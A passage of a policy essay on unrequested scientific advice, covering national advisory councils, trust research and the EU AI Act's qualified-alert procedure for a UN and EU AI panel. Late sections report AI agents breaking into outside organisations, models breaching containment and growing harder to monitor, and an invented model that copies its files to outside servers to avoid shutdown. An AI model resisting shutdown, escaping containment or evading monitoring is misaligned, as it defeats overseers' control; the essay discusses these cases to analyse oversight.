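In another case, two councils divided the work. The ministry asked what research shows about repeated blows to the head in sport. The Health Council found that such blows probably increase the risk of dementia and advised limiting players' exposure. Three months later, the Netherlands Sports Council recommended practical measures, taking into account that people might give up sport if the rules became too strict. Karien Stronks, who chairs the Health Council, said that publishing separately clarified the difference between the two roles. If a scientific panel wanted its warnings to lead to recommendations, it could similarly leave those to a body with other expertise.

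### Whether ministers use requested advice more

Article 24 of the Framework Act requires Dutch ministers to tell parliament their position on requested policy advice within three months. The same requirement applies to unrequested advice, but only if it concerns the main lines of policy. A minister who misses the deadline must explain why. In December 2001, the council that advises on public administration volunteered a report on the Framework Act. The interior minister addressed it in a letter of 8 April 2002 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2002). If the report arrived on the day it was dated, the letter came about three weeks after the deadline.

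A later government bill proposed abolishing the duty to respond, according to its explanatory notes on Officiële bekendmakingen. In a parliamentary record on the same site, opponents cited the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, which thought optional responses did not suit the councils' role in checks and balances. The duty makes it harder for a minister to ignore a report, but the minister can still reject it.

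Evaluations of the Dutch councils are favourable but do not show whether ministers adopt unrequested advice less often. An external committee examined the Health Council's work from 2013 to 2016 and concluded that the council had great authority and a large effect on policy, according to the minister's response on Officiële bekendmakingen. The consultancy KWINK groep evaluated the next five years and found that the council's advice was widely accepted. Both evaluations covered the council's advice as a whole. More than 90% of that advice was requested in recent years, so the council could have earned this reputation even if ministers ignored every report it volunteered.

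Squevin and Aubin (2022), in *Policy advice utilization in Belgian ministerial cabinets*, made the comparison directly. They surveyed 113 advisers who worked on policy for ministers in two French-speaking Belgian governments, between June 2018 and April 2019. Each adviser thought of a recent policy proposal and described one or more pieces of advice about it, 125 in all. For each piece, the adviser gave a score from 0 to 10 for five stages of use: whether the adviser had understood it, mentioned it to colleagues, defended it, seen it influence the minister, and seen it lead to concrete measures. Later stages count for more:

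Use = (1 × understood + 2 × mentioned + 3 × defended + 4 × influenced + 5 × applied) / 15

Advice that staff read closely and discussed, but then dropped, would score (10 + 20) / 15, or only 2 out of 10.

Squevin and Aubin expected ministers' staff to make more use of advice they had requested, but found no striking difference and concluded that sending unrequested advice is not necessarily fruitless. This is encouraging for advisers who volunteer, but staff could only describe advice that they remembered and that concerned a proposal they had worked on. The survey would probably have missed an unrequested report on a subject the government was ignoring.

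A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose ministers' staff notice 80 out of 100 requested reports but only 20 out of 100 unrequested ones, and every report scores 7 if they notice it and 0 if they don't. A survey of the reports they remember would give an average of 7 for both kinds, but the true averages would be 5.6 for requested reports and 1.4 for unrequested ones.

The Belgian sample also included advice from civil servants, trade unions and consulting firms, which have contacts and bargaining power that a scientific panel lacks. Another Belgian study, *Institutionalized advisory systems*, covered nine Flemish advisory councils but measured how satisfied their own members were, which is a poor guide to what ministers did with the advice.

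### Why a low adoption rate could mislead

Even a complete count of adopted reports could make unrequested advice look less effective than it is. Ministers tend to ask about subjects they intend to act on. Advisers have most reason to volunteer a report when ministers are doing nothing, and Dutch law created the power to do so largely for that situation. In the following invented example, a request has no effect on whether a government adopts a report.

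| Government's attitude to the subject | Requested reports adopted | Unrequested reports adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to act | 60 of 80 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Unwilling to act | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| All subjects | 65 of 100 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Overall, the government adopts requested reports almost twice as often as unrequested ones, but only because most unrequested reports are on subjects where it is unwilling to act. If the advisers had waited to be asked about those subjects, the government would have adopted four fewer reports.

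Selection can also make unrequested advice look better than it is. A council that volunteers only two or three reports a year can save them for subjects on which it has unusually strong evidence, or wait until a minister is likely to be receptive. To measure the effect of a request, researchers would have to compare requested and unrequested reports that covered similar subjects, had similar evidence, and went to governments equally willing to act. None of the Dutch or Belgian studies does this.

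### David Nutt and the drugs council

In 2007 the British government asked the drugs council whether cannabis should move from class C, the least serious legal category, to class B. In its May 2008 report, the council advised leaving it in class C, but Jacqui Smith, the Home Secretary, moved it to class B. No council member lost their position over that advice.

David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist, became chair later that year. In January 2009 he published a scientific journal article comparing taking ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding causes a serious injury or other harm about once in 350 outings, compared with once in 10,000 for ecstasy. Smith rebuked him, and he apologised for any offence. In a lecture at King's College London that July, he argued that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. The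 Centre for Crime and Justice Studies published the lecture in October. The next day Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith, asked him to resign.

Johnson explained in a letter to the *Guardian* that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". The lecture was Nutt's own and not the council's advice, so he had not used the council's power to choose its subjects, and Johnson was not objecting to that power. On cannabis, Nutt repeated a conclusion that the council had already given ministers at their request, but this time he gave it in a lecture and openly criticised ministers. The content also mattered, because Johnson would probably not have dismissed him for a lecture praising the government's policy.

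Nutt saw himself as a scientist explaining evidence to the public, and many scientists agreed. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks. In 2010 the government published principles for its treatment of scientific advisers, in which it protected their freedom to speak in public but asked them to make clear in what capacity they were speaking. Nutt founded his own committee on drugs that January and continued to advise the public. The government elected that May continued a review of the council, according to the Home Office's *Report of the 2010 NDPB Review of the Advisory Council*, but kept the council.

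### The American ozone letter

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on limits for common air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires the committee to review these limits every five years and recommend changes. For ozone, which damages the lungs, the committee unanimously recommended a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, but in March 2008 Stephen Johnson, the head of the EPA, chose 75.

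The following month the committee wrote to him about his decision without being asked. Its members said that they did not endorse the new limit as sufficiently protective and that it failed to provide the "adequate margin of safety" that the Act requires.

No one had asked for the letter at that point, but the disagreement was over its content. It restated a recommendation that Johnson had rejected when the committee gave it at the proper time. The committee normally advises the EPA by public letter, but this one went further than earlier letters by judging whether the EPA had complied with the law. Scientists can determine how many people have breathing problems at 75 parts per billion, but how large a margin of safety is adequate depends partly on how much risk people should have to accept.

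When a federal appeals court upheld the limit for human health in 2013, it found that the committee had not made clear how far its recommendation rested on science and how far on policy, which made it easier for the EPA to depart from the recommendation. In its next review, in 2014, the committee separated the two. It gave 60 to 70 as the range that the science supported and, as a matter of policy, advised the EPA to choose a level below 70. The EPA chose 70 in 2015.

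| Advice | Did the government request it? | Forum | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| British council on cannabis, 2008 | Yes | Official report | Rejected it |
| Nutt on drug harms, 2009 | No | Public lecture and pamphlet | Dismissed him |
| American committee's ozone range | Yes, by law | Official letter | Chose a weaker limit |
| American committee's objection, 2008 | No | Official letter | Kept its limit |

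Both governments rejected unwelcome advice that they had asked for, so waiting for a request would not have prevented either dispute, although it would have spared Nutt his dismissal and the EPA a public rebuke. These two cases became famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often unrequested advice causes trouble. The Dutch council is a useful contrast, because it volunteered 14 reports in five years and still gets most of its work from the ministries that pay for it.

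### When advisers keep to the government's questions

Advisers who mostly wait for questions can be left out of decisions, as Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was during the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2020 the government's Eat Out to Help Out scheme paid half the cost of restaurant meals, up to £10 a person, from Monday to Wednesday. The scheme encouraged people from different households to sit together indoors. Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, who chaired SAGE, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody had consulted them before the government announced it.

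The government announced the scheme almost four weeks before it began. A body used to choosing its own subjects could have spent that time estimating how many infections the scheme would cause. Ministers might still have gone ahead to save jobs, but they would have had to defend the decision against a published figure. The economist Thiemo Fetzer later estimated that the scheme accounted for between 8% and 17% of new clusters of infection over the period he studied. The government disputed his estimate.

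In its first report, in July 2024, the Inquiry found that advisers before the pandemic had lacked enough freedom to express differing views, and that groupthink had often undermined their advice. Britain had prepared mainly for the wrong disease, influenza. In its second report, in November 2025, the Inquiry recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly so that a wider range of people could take part.

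These findings support giving advisers more freedom, but letting them choose their subjects would not prevent groupthink. Experts who all expect influenza will probably volunteer reports about influenza. The Inquiry also criticised ministers for not making their objectives clear, which suggests a different remedy, that governments ask better questions.

#### A rival to SAGE

In May 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, set up a group of scientists called Independent SAGE, which gave advice without waiting for the government to ask better questions. The group objected to the narrowness of the official advice and to the government keeping SAGE's membership secret. It held its first meeting live on YouTube, and the government published a list of SAGE's participants the same day, though the government had already been under pressure to do so.

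Independent SAGE chose its own subjects and made recommendations. It argued that 1 June was too early to reopen English schools more widely, and later called for a strategy to eliminate the virus. It had no mandate and no duty to represent scientists who disagreed, so it could publish quickly and take a clear position. But its name made it easy to confuse with the official SAGE. Some of its members, including the psychologist Susan Michie, also sat on SAGE's subgroups, so the public could hear scientists criticise the government while they were also advising it.

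Nutt's committee on drugs and Independent SAGE both filled gaps that governments had left. If official advisers may answer only the government's questions, scientists will therefore still raise other subjects in public, but without the official body's access to data, review procedures or obligation to hear different views.

### Advising 193 governments

The UN panel is less exposed to the kind of pressure that Johnson put on Nutt, because no single minister appointed its members or can dismiss them. The British case is more relevant to members who also advise their own governments, since a minister could drop them from a national post over something they said on the panel.

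The UN panel's lack of a single client also means that nobody has to respond to its briefs. The Dutch duty to respond works because one minister is responsible for each subject and parliament can demand an explanation. No one holds that position for all UN member states, and a government can leave a brief unread without explaining why. Officials from the Dutch council's clients may also observe a committee's meetings and point out which questions they need it to answer, though they take no part in its conclusions. If all 193 member states sent one observer each to the UN panel's meetings, the observers would outnumber its members almost five to one.

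Unwilling governments are less of an obstacle to an international panel, however. A national council advises only one government, so if that government refuses to act, the advice has failed, at least for the time being. A UN brief can succeed in some countries and fail in others, as the ICES warning about ships' scrubbers did when Denmark, Finland and Sweden acted before their neighbours. Researchers measuring the influence of the panel's briefs would therefore have to look at individual countries, including those whose delegates in New York showed no interest.

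Researchers would also need requested briefs for comparison. The UN panel has chosen the subject of every brief so far, so nobody can tell whether governments would make more use of briefs they had asked for. If member states create a request channel in 2027 and the panel can still choose other subjects, it will start to produce both kinds, as the Dutch council does. Researchers could then compare how governments use them, if the panel labels each brief as requested or unrequested and governments record what they did with it.

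## Whether unrequested advice costs a panel its credibility

A government may ignore one brief and still read the next, unless it has stopped trusting the panel. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that bodies linking science and policy "lose authority and wither" when political legitimacy and scientific credibility fall out of balance.

People who oppose unrequested advice often argue that it would damage a panel's credibility. This argument combines two separate claims. One is that audiences trust advisers less for raising a subject nobody asked about, and the other is that audiences trust them less for recommending a policy.

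To test the claim about raising a subject, researchers would have to give two groups the same text and tell only one that a government had requested it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a scientific panel. Nearly all the research is about recommendations, and most of it measures what the public thinks of individual climate scientists.

### What happens when scientists recommend policies

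According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, John Kotcher and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. They recruited 1,235 Americans, who read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one of six Facebook posts under his name. One post reported only that carbon dioxide had passed a certain level. Three others added the risks, the pros and cons of two policies, or a general call for action. The last two endorsed a specific policy, either limiting emissions from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

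Jacobs reports in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* that Wilson lost credibility only when he endorsed nuclear power. His posts covered almost the whole range from stating a finding to recommending a policy, and neither the post that gave a warning nor the one that reviewed options measurably reduced his credibility. But only about 200 people read each post, too few to rule out a small loss.

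In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues tested whether controversy explained the result. They showed 2,453 American adults a scientist's statement on one of four subjects. Some versions gave only information, and others also proposed an uncontroversial or a controversial measure. The table shows how much each proposal changed the scientist's credibility compared with information alone. The figures come from Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), which they published after finding errors in their data. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

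| Subject | Uncontroversial measure | Controversial measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

Only one of the eight proposals clearly lowered the scientist's credibility, and three raised it. Readers usually noticed the scientist was trying to persuade them but didn't seem to mind. When the scientist proposed the controversial flu measure, readers were less likely to think the scientist wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to suspect a political motive.

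In *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (2023), Agley, Xiao and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of a recommendation from that of a finding. They showed 1,526 American adults a post reporting that face masks could reduce the spread of Covid-19. Half saw a version that also included the researchers' recommendation that everyone start wearing masks immediately. The recommendation made no detectable difference to trust in scientists generally or in the mask research, although the experiment was large enough to detect a small effect.

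Agley and colleagues found weak evidence that liberals trusted the post's author more when the post included the recommendation, and that conservatives trusted the author less. They tested five measures of trust, so this result could easily be chance.

*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the Netherlands in which 996 adults read an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version the scientist kept to the facts, and in the other he also urged readers and the government to act. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. People who worried little about climate change tended to rate him lower than the neutral scientist. The advocate's readers were no more likely to feel called to action than the neutral scientist's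 readers.

That article originally answered a question from a visitor to a Dutch climate website. Van Sebille and colleagues replaced the question in the title with a statement in both versions, so their study can't show whether being asked mattered.

However, *Preregistration*, the plan for a large American study of trust in climate scientists, cites an experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020). Participants who read that individuals or governments needed to change their behaviour or policies tended to trust climate scientists less.

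Scientists who go beyond recommending and join protests also seem to lose a little credibility. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 491 Americans that people considered an activist scientist slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures. In a second study, of 636 people, civil disobedience also reduced trust in the scientist's field. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found no loss of credibility among 2,856 Americans, but it compared scientists who joined a protest with scientists who endorsed it, not with scientists who stayed out of it.

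*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this research. It found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines credibility, and any effect tends to be modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. It is therefore hard to defend a general rule that recommendations destroy trust. The main exceptions are recommendations that divide the audience, and many recommendations about AI would divide governments.

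### When *Nature* endorsed a candidate

The largest loss of trust followed an intervention in party politics, when the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and told half about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design.

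Hearing of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Even without hearing of it, they trusted the journal less than Biden supporters did, and hearing of it made the gap about three and a half times as wide.

They also acted on their distrust. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid-19, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 23% of those who knew about the endorsement. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, though by much less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement didn't noticeably change anyone's view of the candidates.

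For the UN panel, the nearest equivalent to endorsing a candidate would be taking one government's side against another's, for example in a dispute between the United States and China over controls on AI chips. The panel could do this unintentionally if governments had already taken sides on a measure it recommended.

Zhang also found that trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had been sure of one. Van Sebille and colleagues describe similar research by Rabinovich and colleagues (2012), who found that scientists lost trust when they tried to persuade an audience that expected them only to inform.

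These results matter for the UN panel because it has promised not to prescribe policy. If it broke that promise, it would probably lose more trust than a body like ICES, whose clients know that it makes recommendations. By the same reasoning, unrequested briefs are less likely to damage trust, since governments knew from the resolution to expect them. If governments want recommendations, changing the panel's mandate first would protect its credibility better than encouraging it to stretch the present one.

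### What the public wants from scientists

The experiments come mainly from the United States, whose politics are unusually polarised. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people what part scientists should play in policy. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter gave neutral answers to such questions, so roughly half were in favour.

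This gives some support to panels that make recommendations, but respondents were thinking of scientists in general, not of 40 people with official standing. People who approve of advocacy in principle may also reject a recommendation they dislike. The survey was online, and in India, Kenya, Nigeria and some other countries it was in English or French, so it probably overrepresented educated people there.

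Cologna and colleagues also asked about the priorities of science, which is the closest their survey comes to the question of who should choose a panel's subjects. People who trusted scientists less were more likely to think that science paid too little attention to public health, energy and poverty, and too much to military technology. Distrust may have caused these opinions rather than resulted from them. But if neglected priorities do reduce trust, a panel could lose credibility by repeatedly choosing subjects its audience considers secondary, even if its findings are accurate. That risk would probably be greatest with the G77, which wanted more attention to development.

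### Advice that people did not ask for

Psychologists have compared requested and unrequested advice directly, but between individuals. Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann's *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004) reports four studies in which experts or software advised people choosing between options. When unrequested advice contradicted people's first impressions, they tended to choose the opposite on purpose. Psychologists call this reactance, a reaction against a perceived threat to one's freedom.

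Blaine Landis, Colin Fisher and Jochen Menges found in *How Employees React to Unsolicited and Solicited Advice in the Workplace* (2022) that employees were more likely to attribute unrequested advice to selfish motives and requested advice to a wish to help. This made them less inclined to use advice they hadn't asked for.

A minister who has just announced a policy may react badly to a brief that undermines it. This reaction is less likely when the panel leaves the choice open, or when it raises a new issue on which the minister has no first impression to defend. The risk is greatest when a panel makes an unrequested recommendation on a subject where governments have already made up their minds.

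Most governments also agreed beforehand that the UN panel could choose the subjects of its briefs. This makes them more like a patient who has asked a doctor to mention anything worrying than an employee interrupted by a colleague. In the Belgian survey, ministers' staff used unrequested advice about as much as advice they had sought, which suggests that professional readers resent unrequested advice less than shoppers do. Unlike shoppers, however, governments have reason to resent advice that a rival government can quote against them.

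### False alarms

A panel that keeps to warnings can still lose trust by being wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 developments, the panel warned about 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, and 64% of its warnings were right. That percentage depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless developments that the panel wrongly warns about:

| False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | False alarms | Probability that a warning is right |
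|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

If a panel let its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, more than two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong, even though it would still be right about four out of five harmless developments. This is because harmless developments far outnumber dangerous ones.

The best evidence on how people respond to false alarms comes from weather forecasting. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found a more modest effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), an experiment in which people decided whether to treat roads against ice. Slightly fewer false alarms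 made little difference, but people followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. The UN panel could similarly state its confidence in each warning, even where it can't give a number.

Tornado warnings are frequent, though, and everybody soon knows whether the tornado came. The UN panel has issued two briefs, only one of them mainly a warning, so governments have little to judge it by and each mistake counts for more. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that the panel is good, with 64% of its warnings right, or poor, with 31% right. After one false alarm, the probability that the panel is good falls from 50% to about 34%:

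0.36 / (0.36 + 0.69) ≈ 0.34

Yet even the good panel has a 36% chance of getting its first warning wrong.

A panel can issue more warnings without becoming less reliable. If it examines twice as many developments with the same care, it will issue twice as many warnings and the same share will be right. Its reliability falls when it lowers its standard of evidence. It can improve its reliability by choosing more carefully what to examine, though it might discard some real dangers while choosing. If 30% of the developments it examined were dangerous instead of 10%, 63% of its warnings would be right even with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

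Governments may also struggle to tell when a warning about AI was false. In its first brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separated what the Hugging Face break-in showed from how more capable agents might behave later. This distinction is careful science, but it means a quiet year would not prove the warning wrong. And if governments tighten their safeguards and nothing happens, some people will say there was never any danger.

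### Missed dangers

A panel that stays quiet to avoid false alarms can also lose credibility if it fails to warn of a real danger. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues surveyed people in tornado-prone parts of the United States for *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015). Those who thought the warning system was inaccurate, whether because of false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would take shelter after the next warning.

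A panel that waits to be asked can still be blamed for its advice. In March 2009, Italian officials called a meeting of scientists to advise them on a series of small earthquakes near the city of L'Aquila, and one official told the public there was no danger. A week later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and the official of manslaughter, although an appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. The scientists' reputations suffered because the public had heard reassurance instead of a warning.

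### How governments have received the UN panel's work

There is little public evidence on whether the UN panel's publications have raised or lowered governments' trust in it. No government is known to have rejected the July report or either brief as overreach, and no national law or policy is known to cite them. The American complaint about overreach came in February 2026, more than four months before the panel published anything, so it can't have been a reaction to unrequested advice.

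The clearest response from an official body is *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), an article by Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission. It appeared 12 days after the first brief and treated the brief as a scientific warning with lessons for human rights. The commission is a state institution, but it doesn't speak for Lebanon's government. Academic critics have responded in more detail, objecting mainly to how the panel chose and framed the incident.

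The press covered the July report, but not always accurately. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), which fairly summarised one of the panel's concerns. In Engadget, Moon's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (2026) emphasised the speed of AI development. But The Jerusalem Post ran the headline *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, when Bengio had said, according to Xinhua, that science cannot guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Readers who find such a headline absurd may blame the panel for it.

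The lack of open complaints from governments could mean that they accept the panel's right to choose its subjects, or that few ministers have read its briefs. The panel has also given powerful governments little reason to object so far, since its first brief dealt mainly with a company's AI agents and its second with a subject that developing countries had asked about. An unrequested finding that embarrasses a major government will test the panel's credibility more.

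## The European Union's qualified alert and other rules for unrequested advice

The EU's Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, the AI Act's term for a reasoned notice that a particular general-purpose AI model may pose a serious risk. The panel can do this even if no official has asked it to examine the model, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. By contrast, the UN panel addresses its briefs to every government, and none of them has to reply.

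### How an alert works

Articles 68 and 90 of the AI Act give the panel this power, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the procedure.

Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. An alert can therefore be about which rules apply to a model, even if the model has not yet harmed anyone.

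Suspicion is a low standard of evidence, but the alert has to be about a specific model. The panel could not use an alert to give a general warning like the one in the UN panel's first brief, which said that AI agents are becoming harder to control.

Members may decide "at any time" to prepare an alert on their own initiative, without permission from the chair or the Commission. The same clause lets them start the panel's other tasks unasked, such as developing ways to test models. To gather evidence, three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with companies or other interested groups. The Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions.

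Issuing the alert takes a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes out of 60. Members who don't vote therefore count against it, so if only 40 take part, more than three-quarters of them must vote in favour. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, which counts members who don't reply as agreeing. If that applied to alerts, members who didn't reply would help an alert pass.

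The alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, along with anything else the panel considers relevant. It doesn't have to propose a measure, so it is closer to a warning than to a recommendation. The panel's other work isn't limited to warnings. The regulation refers to its "opinions or recommendations" and contains nothing like the UN panel's "non-prescriptive" rule.

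The experts send the alert through a secure interface, which also lets them correct or withdraw it. The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and either close it or use its powers to request documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures. Before using those powers, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If the AI Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start on the day it receives everything it asked for.

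The AI Office has to consider an alert but doesn't have to investigate, since under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts more strongly, as notices "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the "may" in Article 90 probably prevails.

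It is unclear whether the public would ever see an alert. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests, but this rule doesn't mention alerts. A lawyer could argue that an alert counts as an opinion because alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's official tasks. Even then, an alert about a company's model could contain enough business secrets for the Secretariat to withhold much of it.

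### How the same panel answers requests

The AI Office can ask the panel for advice directly. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI products follow the law, must send their requests through the AI Office. The Office has two weeks to decide whether a request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account how much work the panel can handle.

| | Qualified alert | Request from a national authority |
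|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | Panel members | The authority, if the AI Office agrees |
| Who does the work | Members who volunteer | A lead expert (the rapporteur) and two contributors, whom the Commission appoints |
| Vote that the regulation requires | 31 of 60 members | None, though the rules of procedure could add one |
| Right to payment | None | The regulation guarantees it for tasks that the AI Office requests |
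| If the AI Office declines | It closes the alert and need not explain | It must give reasons |
| Publication | Unclear | Yes, except for confidential material |

The AI Office must give a national authority an explanation when it turns down a request for help, but the regulation doesn't require one when the Office closes an alert that most of the panel supported. The payment rule also favours requests, because experts have a right to be paid for work on a question from the AI Office but not for work on an alert. This could discourage the slow work of looking for dangers that nobody has noticed, though few experts would stay silent about a serious danger because they weren't paid.

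#### An invented model on both routes

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron (the model, votes and dates are invented). A panel member reads a study in which Heron copied its files to outside servers when an operator tried to shut it down. She and two colleagues repeat the test on the public version, see the same behaviour in 3 of 20 trials, and draft an alert. If 34 members vote for it, 9 vote against and 17 don't reply, the alert passes. If only 29 vote for it and 9 against, it fails, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

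The AI Office receives the alert on 2 April and asks for the test records. It gets them on 10 April, so it must decide by 24 April. It might inform the AI Board and then demand the company's own test results. Or it might close the alert, in which case the three experts may never learn why.

Now suppose nobody on the panel has read the study, but Portugal's authority finds Heron running a hospital's booking system and asks for help testing it. The AI Office approves, and the Commission appoints three experts. They report that the system gives some patients the wrong appointment times. This helps the authority, but the experts have had no reason to try shutting Heron down.

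The three experts behind the alert might also want the company's internal documents. The panel can ask the Commission to demand them, but only if a rapporteur makes the request and at least a third of the members authorise it. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for a task, so members acting on their own initiative might not have one. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert based on the documents would then have to come from members who had not read them.

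### Limits on the panel's independence

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the panel's Secretariat. The panel adopts its rules of procedure "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat", so the AI Office, which receives the alerts, also helps write the rules for issuing them. An alert needs "at least" a simple majority, so the rules could set a higher threshold. The Secretariat can't impose one alone, because a majority of the panel must also vote for the rules. The main danger is that the Secretariat blocks a change the panel wants.

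The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair, on the panel's recommendation, and decides who serves a second two-year term. Members who hope to stay on may be reluctant to annoy the Commission. But the AI Act bars them from taking instructions from anyone. The Commission may end the term of a member who resigns, breaks confidentiality or loses their independence from AI companies, but sending an unwelcome alert is not a ground for dismissal.

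Members' declaration of confidentiality bars them from revealing confidential information they acquire through the panel's work. If the AI Office closed the alert about Heron, the members who wrote it could still discuss the published study in public, but not the company's internal records, and they might not be free to mention the alert at all. The UN panel, by contrast, can publish whatever it finds but has no procedure for obtaining a company's documents.

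### The panel's record since June 2026

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts during the twelve months from August 2025, before its full powers over AI models began. But it appointed the experts only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so no one could issue an alert for the first ten of those months.

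The break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, seven weeks into the panel's term. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used the powers later that month, to demand information from leading developers. More than 30 companies received requests, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

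Nobody has said publicly who called the panel's special meeting of 9 October. The European Commission writes only that it "was convened". The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes it as a meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She gave the opening remarks, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Her involvement makes it somewhat more likely that the Commission called the meeting, but the panel could have invited her.

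No alert is public either. The Commission mentions none on its page about the panel or in its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November. The panel may still have sent one, since the Commission may not have to publish alerts.

The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about incidents in which their agents had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. The panel contributed questions to these requests after the October meeting. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment and explain what they had changed as a result.

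The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to an article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Monitoring had been on the panel's agenda in October, so its members may have suggested this question. If they did, it isn't known whether the AI Office had asked them to.

This episode suggests that an alert adds little when the AI Office is already investigating. An alert is mainly useful when the AI Office has missed a risk or would rather not pursue it, because the Office then has to make a decision. No public information indicates that the panel has faced such a case.

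An alert might also fail for legal reasons. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Virkkunen, however, told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle. If the lawyers are right, the panel could raise an alert about a model that escaped from a test and the AI Office might be unable to act on it.

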